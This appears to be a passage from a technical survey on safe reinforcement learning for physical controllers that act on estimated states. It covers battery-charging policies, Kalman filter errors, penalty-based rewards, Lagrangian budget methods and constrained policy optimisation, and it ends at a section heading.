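# Safe reinforcement learning for control when the policy sees only an estimated state

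## Control by a learned policy that sees only an estimate

Safe reinforcement learning is the study of controllers that learn by trial and error while keeping a machine within stated limits. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a numerical score after each one, and adjusts its behaviour to raise the total. In control, the actions are physical, such as a braking force, a motor torque or a charging current, and so are the limits. A car has to stay in its lane, and a battery has to stay below the voltage at which charging damages it. Real controllers receive sensor readings and estimates computed from them, which are always somewhat wrong, but much of the theory assumes that the controller receives the machine's exact state.

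### The control loop

A battery charger contains the whole arrangement on a small scale. Yuan, Li and Zou (2026), in *Filter-Augmented Reinforcement Learning for Battery Fast Charging*, trained a controller to charge a simulated 5 Ah lithium-ion cell from 20% to 80%, which takes it about 25 minutes. Its loop runs once every 20 seconds:

1. A sensor measures the voltage at the cell's terminals.
2. An estimator supplies two quantities that no sensor reads directly: the state of charge (how full the cell is) and the state of health (its present capacity as a fraction of its capacity when new). The raw health figure is noisy, so a filter smooths it.
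3. The policy, a neural network with two hidden layers of 200 units, takes these three numbers and returns a charging current.
4. An action bound clips that current to between 0 and 10 A.
5. The cell charges at the resulting current, its condition changes, and the loop begins again.

Outside the loop sits a separate cut-off, which ends the charge if the terminal voltage reaches 4.5 V, whatever the network's output.

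Three numbers do not describe a battery cell completely. The main danger in fast charging is lithium plating, a deposit of metallic lithium on the negative electrode that ages the cell and can make it unsafe. Plating depends on the anode overpotential, a voltage inside the cell that engineers can measure in a laboratory with an extra electrode but not in a car. The *state* x is the full set of quantities that determine how the system evolves, including the overpotential. The controller uses its sensor readings to compute an *estimate* x̂ of the state, often of only part of it. The *estimation error* is the difference between the state and the estimate.

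### How a policy improves

A *policy* π is the learned rule that maps what the controller receives to an action a. After each action the training program computes a *reward* r. In the charger the reward falls with the distance from the target charge, with high or abruptly changing current, and with voltage above a threshold that depends on the cell's health. The *return* is the discounted sum of rewards from some moment on:

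R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. Yuan and colleagues set it to 0.995, so a reward 75 steps away, about the length of one full charge, is multiplied by 0.69. The policy is trained to maximize expected return.

A *value function* gives the expected return from a state. The action-value function Q(x, a), which is more useful here, gives the expected return after taking action a in state x and following the policy from then on. Q satisfies a recursion called the Bellman equation, in which the value now equals the expected reward plus γ times the value at the next step. With only a few possible actions, a controller could compute Q for each and take the best. But a charging current can take any value in a range, and searching that range at every step is slow.

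Actor-critic methods avoid the search by training two networks together. The critic approximates Q, and the actor is the policy. *Continuous control with deep reinforcement learning* (Lillicrap, Hunt et al., 2015) introduced the version called deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG). It stores every transition (state, action, reward, next state) in a buffer and repeatedly draws random batches from it. For each transition, it computes a target, which is the reward plus γ times the critic's value for the next state and the actor's action in that state, and moves the critic's output towards that target. It then adjusts the actor's parameters to raise the critic's output. If the critic's output for a nearly empty cell is slightly higher at 6 A than at 5 A, the actor's output for that cell gradually increases. DDPG computes the targets with slowly updated copies of both networks, because a critic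 trained on targets from its own latest output tends to diverge.

The weakness of actor-critic training is that the actor maximizes the critic's estimates, including their errors. Suppose two actions are both worth 10, and the critic's value for each is independently off by +1 or −1 with equal chance. The higher of the two values averages 10.5, even though the errors average zero. *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods* (Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger, 2018) showed that this overestimation arises in actor-critic training and compounds because the critic's targets are computed from its own estimates. The paper's remedy, TD3 (twin delayed DDPG), trains two critics and uses the smaller value in the target, updates the actor less often than the critics, and adds a little noise to the target action so that similar actions receive similar values. The battery charger uses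 TD3.

Two other algorithms, SAC and PPO, recur in work on safety. *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications* (Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues, 2018) describes SAC, whose actor outputs a probability distribution over actions. Its objective adds a bonus for entropy, the spread of that distribution, so the policy keeps trying different actions. Like DDPG and TD3, SAC reuses old data. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) proposed PPO, which collects fresh data with the current policy for every round of updates. PPO estimates each action's advantage, meaning how much better the action turned out than the value function predicted, and makes actions with a positive advantage more probable. It clips the objective so that raising an action's probability more than a set fraction, typically 20%, above its old value brings no further gain. On seven simulated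 robot tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1, PPO averaged 0.82 with clipping and −0.39 without it.

None of these four algorithms includes a safety limit, and in their basic form they assume that the policy's input is the true state. Lillicrap and colleagues explicitly assume that the environment is fully observed. The same code runs unchanged on x̂, but the critic then learns the average return over all the true states that produced a given estimate during training. If an estimate usually accompanies a harmless state and occasionally a dangerous one, the critic gives it a value in between, and the actor learns from that value.

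### Where the estimate comes from and how it goes wrong

The standard estimator is the Kalman filter, which combines a prediction with a measurement and weights each by its reliability. Welch and Bishop (2004), in *An Introduction to the Kalman Filter*, distinguish the estimate before a measurement from the estimate after it, each with its own error variance. For a single quantity the update takes three lines. Let x̂⁻ be the prediction with variance P⁻, and z the measurement with noise variance R. Then

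- the gain is K = P⁻ / (P⁻ + R);
- the new estimate is x̂ = x̂⁻ + K(z − x̂⁻);
- the new variance is P = (1 − K)P⁻.

Suppose a cell's predicted health is 0.900 with a standard deviation of 0.01, and a reading gives 0.930 with a standard deviation of 0.02. The variances are 0.0001 and 0.0004, so K = 0.2. The estimate moves a fifth of the way towards the reading, to 0.906, and its standard deviation shrinks to about 0.009. Before the next reading, the filter adds a little variance to account for whatever may have changed.

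In this formula, the variance P depends only on the assumed noise levels. A filter's calculated uncertainty can therefore be small even when its error is large, as happens with the charger's filter. With 2% noise on the health readings, its gain settles near 0.0003, so a reading 0.03 above the prediction moves the estimate by only about 0.00001. The filter's calculated standard deviation is then roughly 0.00035, but Yuan and colleagues measured a root-mean-square error of 0.0062, more than 17 times as large.

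The form of the error matters as much as its size.

*Random noise* differs from reading to reading and averages to zero. In the textbook example *A Kalman Filter in Action*, the filter estimates a constant voltage from readings with 0.1 V of random noise. Averaging a hundred readings reduces the typical error to 0.01 V.

*Bias* is a steady offset that averaging does not remove. A filter can also create it. Yuan and colleagues added noise with zero mean, but the filtered health estimate was still 0.0058 too high on average, which accounts for nearly all of the 0.0062. This is probably because the filter's model predicts no change in health while a real cell declines, so the estimate lags and stays too high. For this cell, the bias is on the cautious side only by luck, because the calibration assigns a lower voltage threshold to a healthier cell.

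*Lag* means that the estimate describes the machine as it was some time ago. The charger's alternative filter, an exponential moving average, takes 2% of each new reading and 98% of the old estimate. On a quantity that falls steadily it runs 49 updates behind. More smoothing removes more noise and adds more lag. (Yuan and colleagues found no lag in their Kalman filter when they compared the two curves statistically, but for a slow steady decline a fixed delay and a fixed offset look almost the same.)

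*Correlated error* persists or builds up from one moment to the next. It can steer the machine the wrong way for seconds at a time, whereas independent noise changes with each reading. In *Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error*, Rober, Jia and How (2026) sent a four-legged robot through an obstacle course using its own odometry, a running calculation of position from sensors in its body. The robot underestimated the distance it had covered by up to 18%, or up to 54 cm after three metres. Errors can also persist when an object is hidden. In *Reinforcement Learning from Real-Robot Interaction without High-Quality State Estimates* (2026), a study of a small humanoid robot learning to score goals, the filter's estimate could go wrong whenever the ball was out of view, and nothing corrected it until the ball reappeared.

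### Four meanings of "safe"

We can write the limit as a function h of the true state x that is positive inside the limit, zero on its edge and negative beyond. The *safe set* is every state with h(x) ≥ 0. For the charger's cut-off, h is 4.5 V minus the terminal voltage. For a robot passing a round obstacle, h is the distance to the obstacle's centre minus the obstacle's radius.

The survey *Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff et al., 2021) ranks the safety of methods by whether they encourage constraint satisfaction, achieve it with probability p, or guarantee it. It lists limits on expected total cost alongside the weakest level. Another survey, *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022), sorts methods into soft, probabilistic and hard categories. A slightly different division is more useful for a policy that acts on an estimate.

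| Meaning of "safe" | Condition on the true state |
|---|---|
| Low expected cost | The total cost of violations, averaged over many runs, stays within a budget d |
| Stated probability over a run | With probability at least 1 − δ, h(x) ≥ 0 at every step of the run |
| Bounded error | h(x) ≥ 0 at every step, for every estimation error up to a bound ε |
| No violation in tests | h(x) ≥ 0 at every step of N recorded runs |

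Constrained Markov decision processes usually maximise return subject to a limit on expected cost. Suppose each step outside the safe set has a cost of one, and the limit is an average cost of one per run. Ninety-nine runs with no violations and one run with a hundred steps outside the safe set meet that limit exactly. For some safety requirements, expected cost is the wrong measure. *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a robot holding a glass, which may let go only when the glass stands on a stable surface. A single release in mid-air is irreversible, even if the average cost is low.

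A probabilistic safety guarantee for each time step is weaker than one for a whole run at the same probability. Brunke and colleagues state their probabilistic condition for each time step. If a charger satisfies its limit with probability 99% at each of 75 steps, and the steps are independent, it completes a whole charge without a violation only 47% of the time. If errors persist from step to step, the violations are concentrated in fewer charges and that figure rises. In the worst case, when no two violations occur in the same charge, it falls to 25%. Guaranteeing 99% for the whole charge in every case requires about 99.987% at each step. Methods that give such guarantees often use a belief, which is a probability distribution over the true states given all measurements and actions so far.

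A bounded-error guarantee involves no probabilities. *Safe Output-Feedback Adaptive Optimal Control of Affine Nonlinear Systems* (2025) gives a typical one. If every state within ε of the first estimate is safe and the estimation error never exceeds ε, a suitably constrained controller keeps the true state safe for all later time. The theorem no longer applies once the error exceeds ε.

Tests need no such assumption, but they prove less. On the obstacle course, Rober and colleagues added a 15 cm sideways error to the odometry drift. A standard safety filter, which corrects unsafe actions using a control barrier function, treated the estimate as exact and avoided collision in 7 of 10 runs. A filter with a learned allowance for the error avoided collision in all 10, though its designers state that it has no formal guarantee. If the ten runs were independent samples of the same conditions, they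 would rule out only collision rates above about 26%, at 95% confidence. Even that figure is a rough guide, because the starting points were evenly spaced rather than random. Still, a proof that relies on an optimistic ε may be less useful than a thousand fair tests.

### Safety during training and after it

Any of these four standards can apply to the finished policy or to the whole process of learning it. The second is far more demanding because learning requires exploration. At the start of training, the charger picked a completely random current 15% of the time and added noise with a standard deviation of 1.25 A to its other choices. These figures later fell to 2% and 0.5 A. The exploration noise stops once training ends. The cells were simulated, and the program replaced each one when its health dropped below 70%. A robot that learns on its own hardware has no such supply of replacements,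 and any violation during training happens on the physical robot.

Zhao and colleagues separate methods that aim for safety after convergence from methods that keep every intermediate policy safe. The first group lets the policy break limits while it learns and steers it with penalties. The second needs more prior knowledge of the system or more cautious exploration. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) recommends combining soft penalties during training with a hard filter at run time. This advice is sensible where the filter has an accurate model and a permitted safe action to fall back on, both of which the review lists as requirements.

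Another advantage of simulation is that the training program has access to the true state. Rober and colleagues used it to penalise true violations when they tuned their learned filter. On a real machine, the reward often has to be computed from the same faulty estimate that the policy receives, so one error can distort both the action and its reward.

### A limit on x, a decision from x̂

The safety constraint h(x) ≥ 0 applies to the true state x, but the policy π(x̂) acts on an estimate x̂. Suppose a robot must stay at least 25 cm from the centre of an obstacle, and it estimates the distance at 35 cm when the true distance is 20 cm. Every check the controller can make passes, although the robot is already 5 cm inside the forbidden zone. Brunke and colleagues explicitly set this problem aside by assuming direct, though possibly noisy, measurements of the state. *Data-assimilated model-informed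 reinforcement learning* (2025) instead starts from the premise that the full state is often unobservable in real applications.

For any safe reinforcement learning method, we therefore need to know how much of its guarantee still holds when x̂ replaces x. This can differ between safety limits on the same machine. The charger's 10 A bound depends on no estimate, and its 4.5 V cut-off depends on one voltage sensor. Its protection against plating depends on a health estimate, a calibration curve from health to voltage, and a reward penalty that the policy may not have learned to respect, so Yuan and colleagues do not guarantee that plating will not occur.

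## Putting a price on unsafe states in the reward

The most direct way to train a controller to stay within a limit is to penalize violations. The reward then contains penalties for time and for unsafe states, and training moves the policy towards the lowest total penalty.

Penalising unsafe states in the reward requires no model of the machine, and it works with DDPG, TD3, SAC and PPO unchanged, since they all accept any reward. It can also outperform more elaborate methods. In *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, Yun, Li and Azizan (2026) trained a simulated vehicle to follow a path designed to leave its lane. When trained using SAC with a high penalty for leaving the lane, the vehicle stayed inside it in all 10,000 test runs. With two algorithms that instead set a budget for violations, it stayed inside in 30% and 64% of runs. Under certain assumptions, a large enough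 penalty provably makes the best policy safe.

### When a penalty makes the best policy safe

The theorem comes from *Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021), which considers a machine with a set of failure states that it should never enter. In some other states, the machine has not yet failed, but no permitted action can prevent it from failing. A robot that has just driven off a shelf and is falling to the floor is in such a state. The remaining states, from which some policy can avoid failure forever, form the *recoverable set*.

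The paper compares two problems. The constrained problem is to maximise the return using only policies that never fail from a recoverable state. The penalised problem allows every policy but subtracts a penalty p on failure. The theorem states that, for every p above some finite threshold p*, all optimal policies of the penalised problem are safe and also solve the constrained problem. Raising the penalty further does no harm in theory, because a safe policy never incurs it.

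The proof compares the values of lost and recoverable states. Suppose every lost state leads to failure within T_f steps, whatever the policy does. The return from a lost state is then at most the reward the machine can collect before failing, minus γ^T_f · p. We can make this bound as low as we like by increasing p. The value of a recoverable state is at least what a safe policy earns from it. So when p is large enough, leaving the recoverable set is never the best choice.

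The argument needs deterministic dynamics, a bounded reward and the bound T_f on the time to failure. It applies to policies that are exactly optimal and act on the true state.

The shelf shows how large the threshold can get. In the paper's example, a robot on a shelf of length L moves at speed v. It loses 1 per unit of time until it reaches the far end, and through a badly designed reward it gains 1 per unit of time while falling. Write τ for the time constant of discounting, so that γ = e^(−1/τ) for one unit of time. Then

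p* = τ(2 − e^(−L/(vτ))) · e^(T_f/τ) − τ.

With L = 1, v = 0.2 and τ = 1, the penalty must exceed 4.4 for a fall lasting 1 unit, 39 for 3 units and 295 for 5 units. The required penalty grows exponentially with the length of the fall because the robot receives it only on landing, and discounting shrinks it throughout the fall. In practice, it is better to apply the penalty at the first sign that failure is inevitable, which here is when the robot crosses the ledge.

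A longer horizon lowers the threshold only up to a point. For a fall of 1 unit, the threshold drops from 59 at τ = 0.2 to 4.4 at τ = 1, then rises to 5.4 at τ = 10. A longer horizon gives more weight to the penalty, but also to the negative reward from the whole drive to the far end of the shelf, which the policy avoids by falling off.

How large the penalty must be also depends on the rest of the reward. For a simulated satellite that should hold a certain orbit, Massiani and colleagues found that any penalty above zero suffices if the satellite is rewarded only for reaching the target. When they rewarded it for being at roughly the right distance, whatever its speed, the threshold rose to 111, because the satellite could also earn that reward in some lost states. Penalizing high speed and thruster use instead raised the threshold to 136. Engineers routinely add terms like these to make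 learning easier.

A neural network does not store a separate value for each state, so when training changes values on one side of the boundary, it also changes values on the other. Massiani and colleagues say that their analysis breaks down in this case and leave open whether a finite penalty still suffices.

SAC's entropy bonus creates a further difficulty, described in *Viability of Future Actions* (Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues, 2025). The bonus gives every action some probability, including unsafe ones, so no finite penalty makes the policy exactly safe when its actions are sampled. If the penalty exceeds a finite threshold, however, the policy's most probable action is safe, and engineers often deploy that action. The penalty has to grow with the weight on entropy, or the bonus outweighs it. But training with more entropy also made a simulated pendulum stay further from its limit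 and withstand stronger disturbances to its actions. A simulated hopping robot also became more robust, but its gait slowed, and in some cases it learned to stand still.

### What a volt costs

Park, Pozzi and colleagues (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning-based Fast Charging Control Strategy for Li-ion Batteries*, presented what they believed to be the first fast-charging strategy to combine model-free reinforcement learning with safety constraints. They used DDPG to charge a simulated cell from 30% to 80%, with a short price list:

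| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
| Each time step before the cell reaches 80% | −0.1 |
| Each step above 4.2 V | −100 per volt of excess |
| Each step above 47 °C | −5 per °C of excess |

An action bound kept the current between 0 and 1.8C, where 1C is the current that would nominally fill the cell in an hour.

With these weights, exceeding the voltage limit by one millivolt for one step adds a penalty of 0.1, the same as an extra step of charging. Suppose a policy could finish 10% sooner by holding the voltage v volts too high throughout. Ignoring discounting, a charge that stays within the limit and takes N steps has a total penalty of 0.1N, while the faster charge has a total of 0.9N × (0.1 + 100v). The faster charge's total is lower only if 90v < 0.01, so v must be below about 0.11 mV. The same calculation for temperature gives about 0.002 °C, so breaking either limit is practically never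 worthwhile.

With these penalties, violations on a fresh cell shrank towards zero during training, and the charging time fell to about 45 minutes. The trained policy kept the cell at its limits, as the fastest safe charge should, first using high current, then holding the temperature constant, and then the voltage.

Park and colleagues also varied the policy's inputs. Their cell model has 61 internal states, mostly lithium concentrations at different points. One policy received all 61, and the other received only the state of charge and the temperature. From the same starting point, both took around 40 minutes, with returns of −4.69 and −5.38 respectively. State of charge and temperature were therefore nearly enough, at least when both were exact and the policy controlled the cell it had trained on.

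Then the researchers imitated ageing by changing the cell's film resistance and heat generation. Without further training, both policies violated the limits, and their returns dropped to −82.16 with 61 inputs and −81.78 with two. Including more of the state in the input did not help. A higher film resistance raises the voltage at the same current, but neither policy received the film resistance or the terminal voltage as an input.

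The steep penalty did not protect the aged cell because it acts only in training, where it shapes the network's parameters. At run time the controller computes a current from its inputs. It does not calculate a reward or compare the voltage with 4.2 V. A penalty ten times as large would have produced much the same behaviour on the fresh cell, and that behaviour would also have failed on the aged cell.

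The returns do not measure how dangerous the violations were. The two-input policy's return was about 76 points lower than on the fresh cell, which could come from exceeding the voltage limit by 20 mV for 38 steps or the temperature limit by 1 °C for 15 steps. Further training on the aged cell brought the returns back to −7.79 with two inputs and −8.19 with 61, while the charging time rose from 45 to 70 minutes. On a real battery, though, a policy has to violate the limits before it can learn from the penalties.

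### Linear, quadratic and terminal penalties

Park and colleagues used linear penalties, so every extra millivolt adds the same penalty. Suppose exceeding the limit by v gains the policy g·v in saved time and incurs a penalty of w·v. If w is larger than g, the best excess is exactly zero, and raising w further doesn't change it. A quadratic penalty w·v² barely penalizes a small excess, so the net gain g·v − w·v² peaks at v = g/(2w), which is above zero for every finite w. Multiplying w by ten makes the excess ten times smaller but doesn't remove it. *CSPO* (2026) notes the same difference for penalties on a policy's expected total cost: smooth penalties typically match the constrained problem exactly only as the weight goes to infinity, while certain penalties with a kink match it at a finite weight. A quadratic penalty suits a soft limit, where only a large excess is harmful.

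A *terminal* penalty is a single deduction from the reward when the run ends. *CaRL* (2025) rewards a driving policy for progress along the route. Colliding or running a red light ends the run and subtracts 1.0 from the reward. Driving off the road or ignoring a stop sign also ends the run but has no terminal penalty, so the vehicle loses only the reward for progress it could still have made.

That works because the driving reward is mostly positive. When the reward at every step is negative, a policy can score higher by ending the run early. If Park and colleagues had stopped each run at the first violation with a fixed penalty of 4, a policy that broke a limit immediately would have scored about −4, better than the −4.69 of the best complete charge. *Visualizing Movement Control Optimization Landscapes* (2019) shows the same problem for an inverted pendulum whose run ends when it strays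 too far. If each step is penalized, one local optimum is to drive the pendulum out of bounds. The usual remedies are a larger terminal penalty or a bonus for every step the run continues. Yuan and colleagues use a terminal penalty of 20 plus 200 times the missing fraction of charge, which comes to 140 if the run ends at the start.

With positive rewards the problem reverses, because ending the run takes away all the reward the policy could still have collected. In *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026), a human expert could stop a robot that was about to go wrong. Treating each stop as a true end made the policy avoid stops above all else, even though the added reward was zero everywhere, and its success rate fell sharply. The fix was to stop the run but have the critic still count the value of the next state, as if the run had continued.

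Rewards that mix positive and negative terms can fail in a less obvious way. In *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations*, Belmonte-Baeza, Cazorla and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated four-legged robot with an arm, using a method that ends runs at random with a probability δ that depends on the violation. In effect, the method multiplies each reward by 1 − δ. Suppose a step earns 1 for the task and loses 3 for power consumption, for a total of −2. If the robot also breaks a limit and δ rises to 0.5, the total improves to −1. Violations and high power consumption tend to occur together in aggressive movements, so the method shrinks the power penalty when it should count most. They therefore rewrote every penalty as a positive reward for good behaviour, such as e^(−power/μ) with a constant μ, so that a violation can only lower the return.

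Delayed harm needs separate treatment. At the discount factor of 0.99 that Park and colleagues used, a penalty 500 steps away counts for 0.7% of its size, so it would have to be about 150 times as large to have the same effect as an immediate one. Battery wear builds up over hundreds of charges, so a penalty for high voltage when it occurs is much easier to learn from than a penalty for the capacity the cell loses months later.

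### What a heavy penalty costs in performance

Engineers hesitate to set a very large penalty because it can make the controller worse at its task. In experiments by Yun and colleagues, a vehicle had to follow a path that swung 2.5 m to each side while staying within 1.8 m of the centre of its lane. With a low penalty, SAC followed the path with a typical sideways error of 0.53 m but stayed in its lane in only 1.8% of runs. With a high penalty, it stayed in its lane in every run, but the error rose to 1.11 m.

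Obeying the limit made some of that increase unavoidable, but most of it arose because the heavy penalty made the policy much more cautious than the limit required. A vehicle that followed the path where it could and stayed at the lane's edge elsewhere would have an error of about 0.35 m, and one that drove straight down the middle would have an error of 1.77 m. A policy that the same researchers trained together with a safety filter had no violations and an error of 0.53 m.

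Caution reduced performance less on the second task, in which a simulated four-rotor drone had to fly a loop that peaks half a metre above a 3 m ceiling. The higher penalty raised the share of safe runs from 47.3% to 99.9%. The position error went from 1.00 to 1.14 m, a difference well within the spread between training runs. In the worst remaining violation, the drone was 4 mm too high. That is an excellent test result for many purposes, but it does not guarantee safety.

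The over-caution probably arises during learning, when random exploration near a limit sometimes carries the machine across it and each crossing brings a huge negative reward. The critic then gives low values to everything near the limit, including actions that are safe without the exploration noise. *CSPO* likewise warns that large weights make the training signal more variable and can lead to overly conservative behaviour.

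Theory can narrow the search for a penalty weight. *Reinforcement Learning based Constrained Optimal Control* (2025) derives bounds for the weights in a task where simulated agents must reach a goal with little total effort. Compared with a penalty weight near the bound, one ten times smaller led to more violations, and one ten times larger led to policies that no longer kept the effort low.

Most engineers have no such bound and find the weight by trial and error. *Position* (2025), a paper that argues for explicit constraints in place of fixed penalties, explains why this is slow. A weight has no meaning on its own, because it only relates quantities with different units. Its effect is hard to predict, and each attempt requires a full training run. With several limits, the weights interact and have to be chosen jointly. In a grid world with holes, *Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration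 via Penalty Regularization* (2026) found that a smaller penalty per hole required a larger weight to get similar behaviour, so a weight from one project is little help in choosing one for the next.

A fixed weight can still work if it is chosen well. In *Gain Tuning Is Not What You Need* (2025), a simulated four-legged robot rewarded only for forward speed tilted by more than 30° and had an estimated violation probability of 0.85. With a well-chosen fixed penalty, the robot stayed within its limits throughout learning, but it walked more slowly than one whose weights adjusted automatically during training.

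### When the penalty or the policy relies on an estimate

So far we have assumed that the training program detects violations without error, which is rarely possible on a real machine. Suppose the voltage sensor in Park's charger read 10 mV too low. The policy would learn to keep the displayed voltage at 4.2 V, when the true voltage was 4.21 V. The penalty at the true voltage would be 1.0 per step, ten times the time penalty, but the program would calculate an excess of zero and apply no penalty. Raising the penalty weight would not help, because the weight is multiplied by the calculated excess.

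Random noise has the opposite effect. Suppose the readings used for the penalty are right on average, but have random errors with a standard deviation of 10 mV that the policy cannot anticipate. The average penalty is then 0.4 per step at a true voltage of exactly 4.2 V, where half the readings show an excess, and less than 0.01 at 20 mV below that limit. Training therefore pushes the voltage somewhat below the limit, which creates an unplanned margin. Errors can also come from the limit itself, as when Yuan and colleagues used a voltage threshold that depends on the cell's health. A policy trained on unfiltered health estimates wore out the simulated cell a quarter sooner than conventional charging did.

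A larger penalty also does not necessarily produce a larger safety margin. *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* (2026) tested this for a policy that had to avoid pillars without observing everything about them. Raising the collision penalty from 0.2 to 5 and then to 10 did not produce the same clearance as a reward for keeping away from the pillars, although an even larger penalty might have. A likely reason is that a collision penalty is zero until contact. A path that just clears every pillar in training gets the same penalty as one that clears them widely, so the policy has no reason to leave room for a larger pillar or an error in position.

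In simulation, the penalty can be based on the true state, so a violation is penalized even when the estimated state looks safe. But training averages the penalty over all the true states that could produce the same estimate, so the policy can still accept a small risk of violation in exchange for more reward. Suppose a violation carries a penalty of 100 and a bolder action saves one time step, which adds 0.1 to the reward. The bolder action then increases the expected reward whenever its risk of a violation is below 0.1%. If the policy takes a risk close to that limit at 75 independent steps, about 7% of runs contain a violation.

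The theorem does not cover this situation. If estimation errors can be arbitrarily large, every useful action may carry some risk, and there may be no perfectly safe policy for a penalty to recover. Massiani and colleagues also show that a penalty works poorly for setting a risk level above zero. In their example, one action is safe and earns nothing, while the other earns a reward and leads to failure. The best policy within the permitted risk takes the unsafe action 10% of the time. With a penalty below 10, the best policy always takes it, and with a penalty above 10, it never does. At exactly 10, both actions have the same value, so every policy is optimal, including one that always fails, and the reward does not favor the one that meets the requirement.

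## Setting a budget for constraint violations during training

A fixed penalty requires the designer to decide how much harm to accept for a given gain in speed. Many researchers prefer to treat the two separately, because a tolerable amount of harm is easier to state. An engineer may not know how much reward to subtract for an unsafe step, but can say that a robot may be in a hazard zone for at most 25 of every 1,000 steps. The task then has its own reward, violations have a separate cost, and the training program searches for the weight between them. Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) argue in *CRAX*, a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, that this relieves the designer of having to balance performance and safety.

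Choosing a fixed weight can take many training runs. In *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025) used 2,000 runs to test 25 weights on each of eight simulated tasks, with ten runs per weight. The weights they then picked for a budget of 25 still missed it, with an average cost of 4.75 on one task and 28.05 on another.

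Choosing a budget still takes judgement. Spoor and colleagues point out that people often set it arbitrarily, and much of the field uses a budget of 25 for very different robots.

### The constrained problem

The formal version is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), for which the field's standard source is Eitan Altman's 1999 book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*. Each step has a cost c as well as a reward r, and the problem is to

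maximise J(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

subject to J_C(π) = E[c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …] ≤ d,

where d is the budget. In the simplest case, c is 1 when h(x) < 0 and 0 otherwise. A machine with several limits can have a separate cost and budget for each.

The definition discounts costs in the same way as rewards, so at γ = 0.99, a run with 1,000 unsafe steps has a discounted cost of only about 100. Most experiments therefore compare the budget with the undiscounted total, which is the number of unsafe steps, and the figures below do the same.

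### Adjusting the weight until the budget holds

Lagrangian methods turn the constrained problem into a series of ordinary ones. They combine return and cost in a single expression, the Lagrangian:

L(π, λ) = J(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d), with λ ≥ 0.

The number λ is the Lagrange multiplier. While λ stays fixed, the term λd is a constant, so maximising L is ordinary reinforcement learning with the reward r − λc. That is a fixed penalty of size λ. The difference is that the program adjusts λ as it trains, by repeating three steps:

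1. Run the current policy for a while and compute its average cost J_C.
2. Replace λ with λ + η(J_C − d), or with zero if the result is negative. The step size η sets how fast λ reacts.
3. Improve the policy on r − λc with PPO or another standard algorithm.

Spoor and colleagues start the multiplier λ at 1.0, set η to 0.035 and collect 20,000 steps per round, or 20 runs of 1,000 steps. Suppose those runs average 45 unsafe steps against a budget of 25. The multiplier then rises to 1 + 0.035 × 20 = 1.7. The cost's share of the policy update is λ/(1 + λ), so it rises from 50% to 63%. The multiplier settles only when the average cost equals the budget, or when λ is zero and the policy stays within the budget.

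The policy can swing above and below its budget many times before it settles. If the next two rounds average 30 and 20 unsafe steps, λ rises to 1.875 and then returns to 1.7. The policy is now within its budget, but the weight on safety is as high as it was after the first violation. Training therefore keeps reducing unsafe steps, λ slowly falls, and the policy exceeds its budget again.

Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, recognised this pattern from control engineering. The multiplier is a running sum of past violations, which makes the standard update an integral controller, and integral controllers tend to overshoot and oscillate. Their remedy is the full proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller:

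λ = K_P(J_C − d) + K_I · I + K_D · (rise in J_C since the last round),

again cut off at zero, where I is the running sum. The proportional term reacts to the present violation. Adding one with K_P = 0.05 to the example changes the three multipliers from 1.7, 1.875 and 1.7 to 2.7, 2.125 and 1.45, so the weight on safety drops as soon as the cost does. The derivative term raises λ whenever the cost is climbing, even if it is still within the budget.

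In tests on a simulated four-legged robot, the proportional term damped the oscillations at budgets from 50 to 200. A much larger step size for the ordinary update also removed them, but λ then jumped between extremes and the return fell.

Others have had less success with PID. *Saute RL* (2022) reports no significant difference between PID and an ordinary Lagrangian method, even after considerable tuning. In one navigation task with a budget of 10, Spoor and colleagues measured a final cost of 27.5 with PID and 9.1 with the ordinary update. The comparison is not quite fair to PID because they tested only one setting, with very small gains. By their formulas, exceeding the budget by 20 unsafe steps adds about 0.004 to the PID multiplier and 0.7 to the ordinary one.

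Newer methods also try to react faster. *CSPO* adds a weight that is active only during a violation, and avoids overshooting by making this weight smaller where the cost is very sensitive to policy changes. *How Does the Lagrangian Guide Safe Reinforcement Learning through Diffusion Models?* (2026) adds a quadratic penalty to the Lagrangian and finds that the multiplier oscillates less. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) treats the ordinary and PID updates as special cases of a controller that estimates disturbances and compensates for them.

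### Limiting the cost of each update

Constrained policy optimisation (CPO), which Joshua Achiam and colleagues introduced in 2017, aims to keep every intermediate policy within the budget. It uses a cost advantage A_C(x, a), which measures how much more cost follows from action a in state x than from the current policy's usual behaviour there. Each update looks for the policy with the highest reward advantage that satisfies

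J_C(current policy) + E[A_C(x, a)]/(1 − γ) ≤ d.

If the current policy has a cost of 22 and the budget is 25, the update may add a predicted cost of up to 3.

The prediction would be exact if it averaged over the states that the new policy visits, but the program has data only from the old policy. CPO therefore also limits how far the new policy may move from the old one. *Safe Continuous Control with Constrained Model-Based Policy Optimization* (Zanger, Daaboul and Zöllner, 2021) describes the practical version, which uses linear approximations of reward and cost and a quadratic approximation of the distance between policies. Stooke and colleagues say CPO nearly satisfies the constraint at every update but needs a slow search for the right step length.

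With a large network and a noisy cost estimate, CPO can end up some way from its budget. In the *CSPO* experiments, CPO had a budget of 25 and finished above it on at least four of nine tasks, with costs between 26.9 and 33.3.

### What a zero duality gap proves

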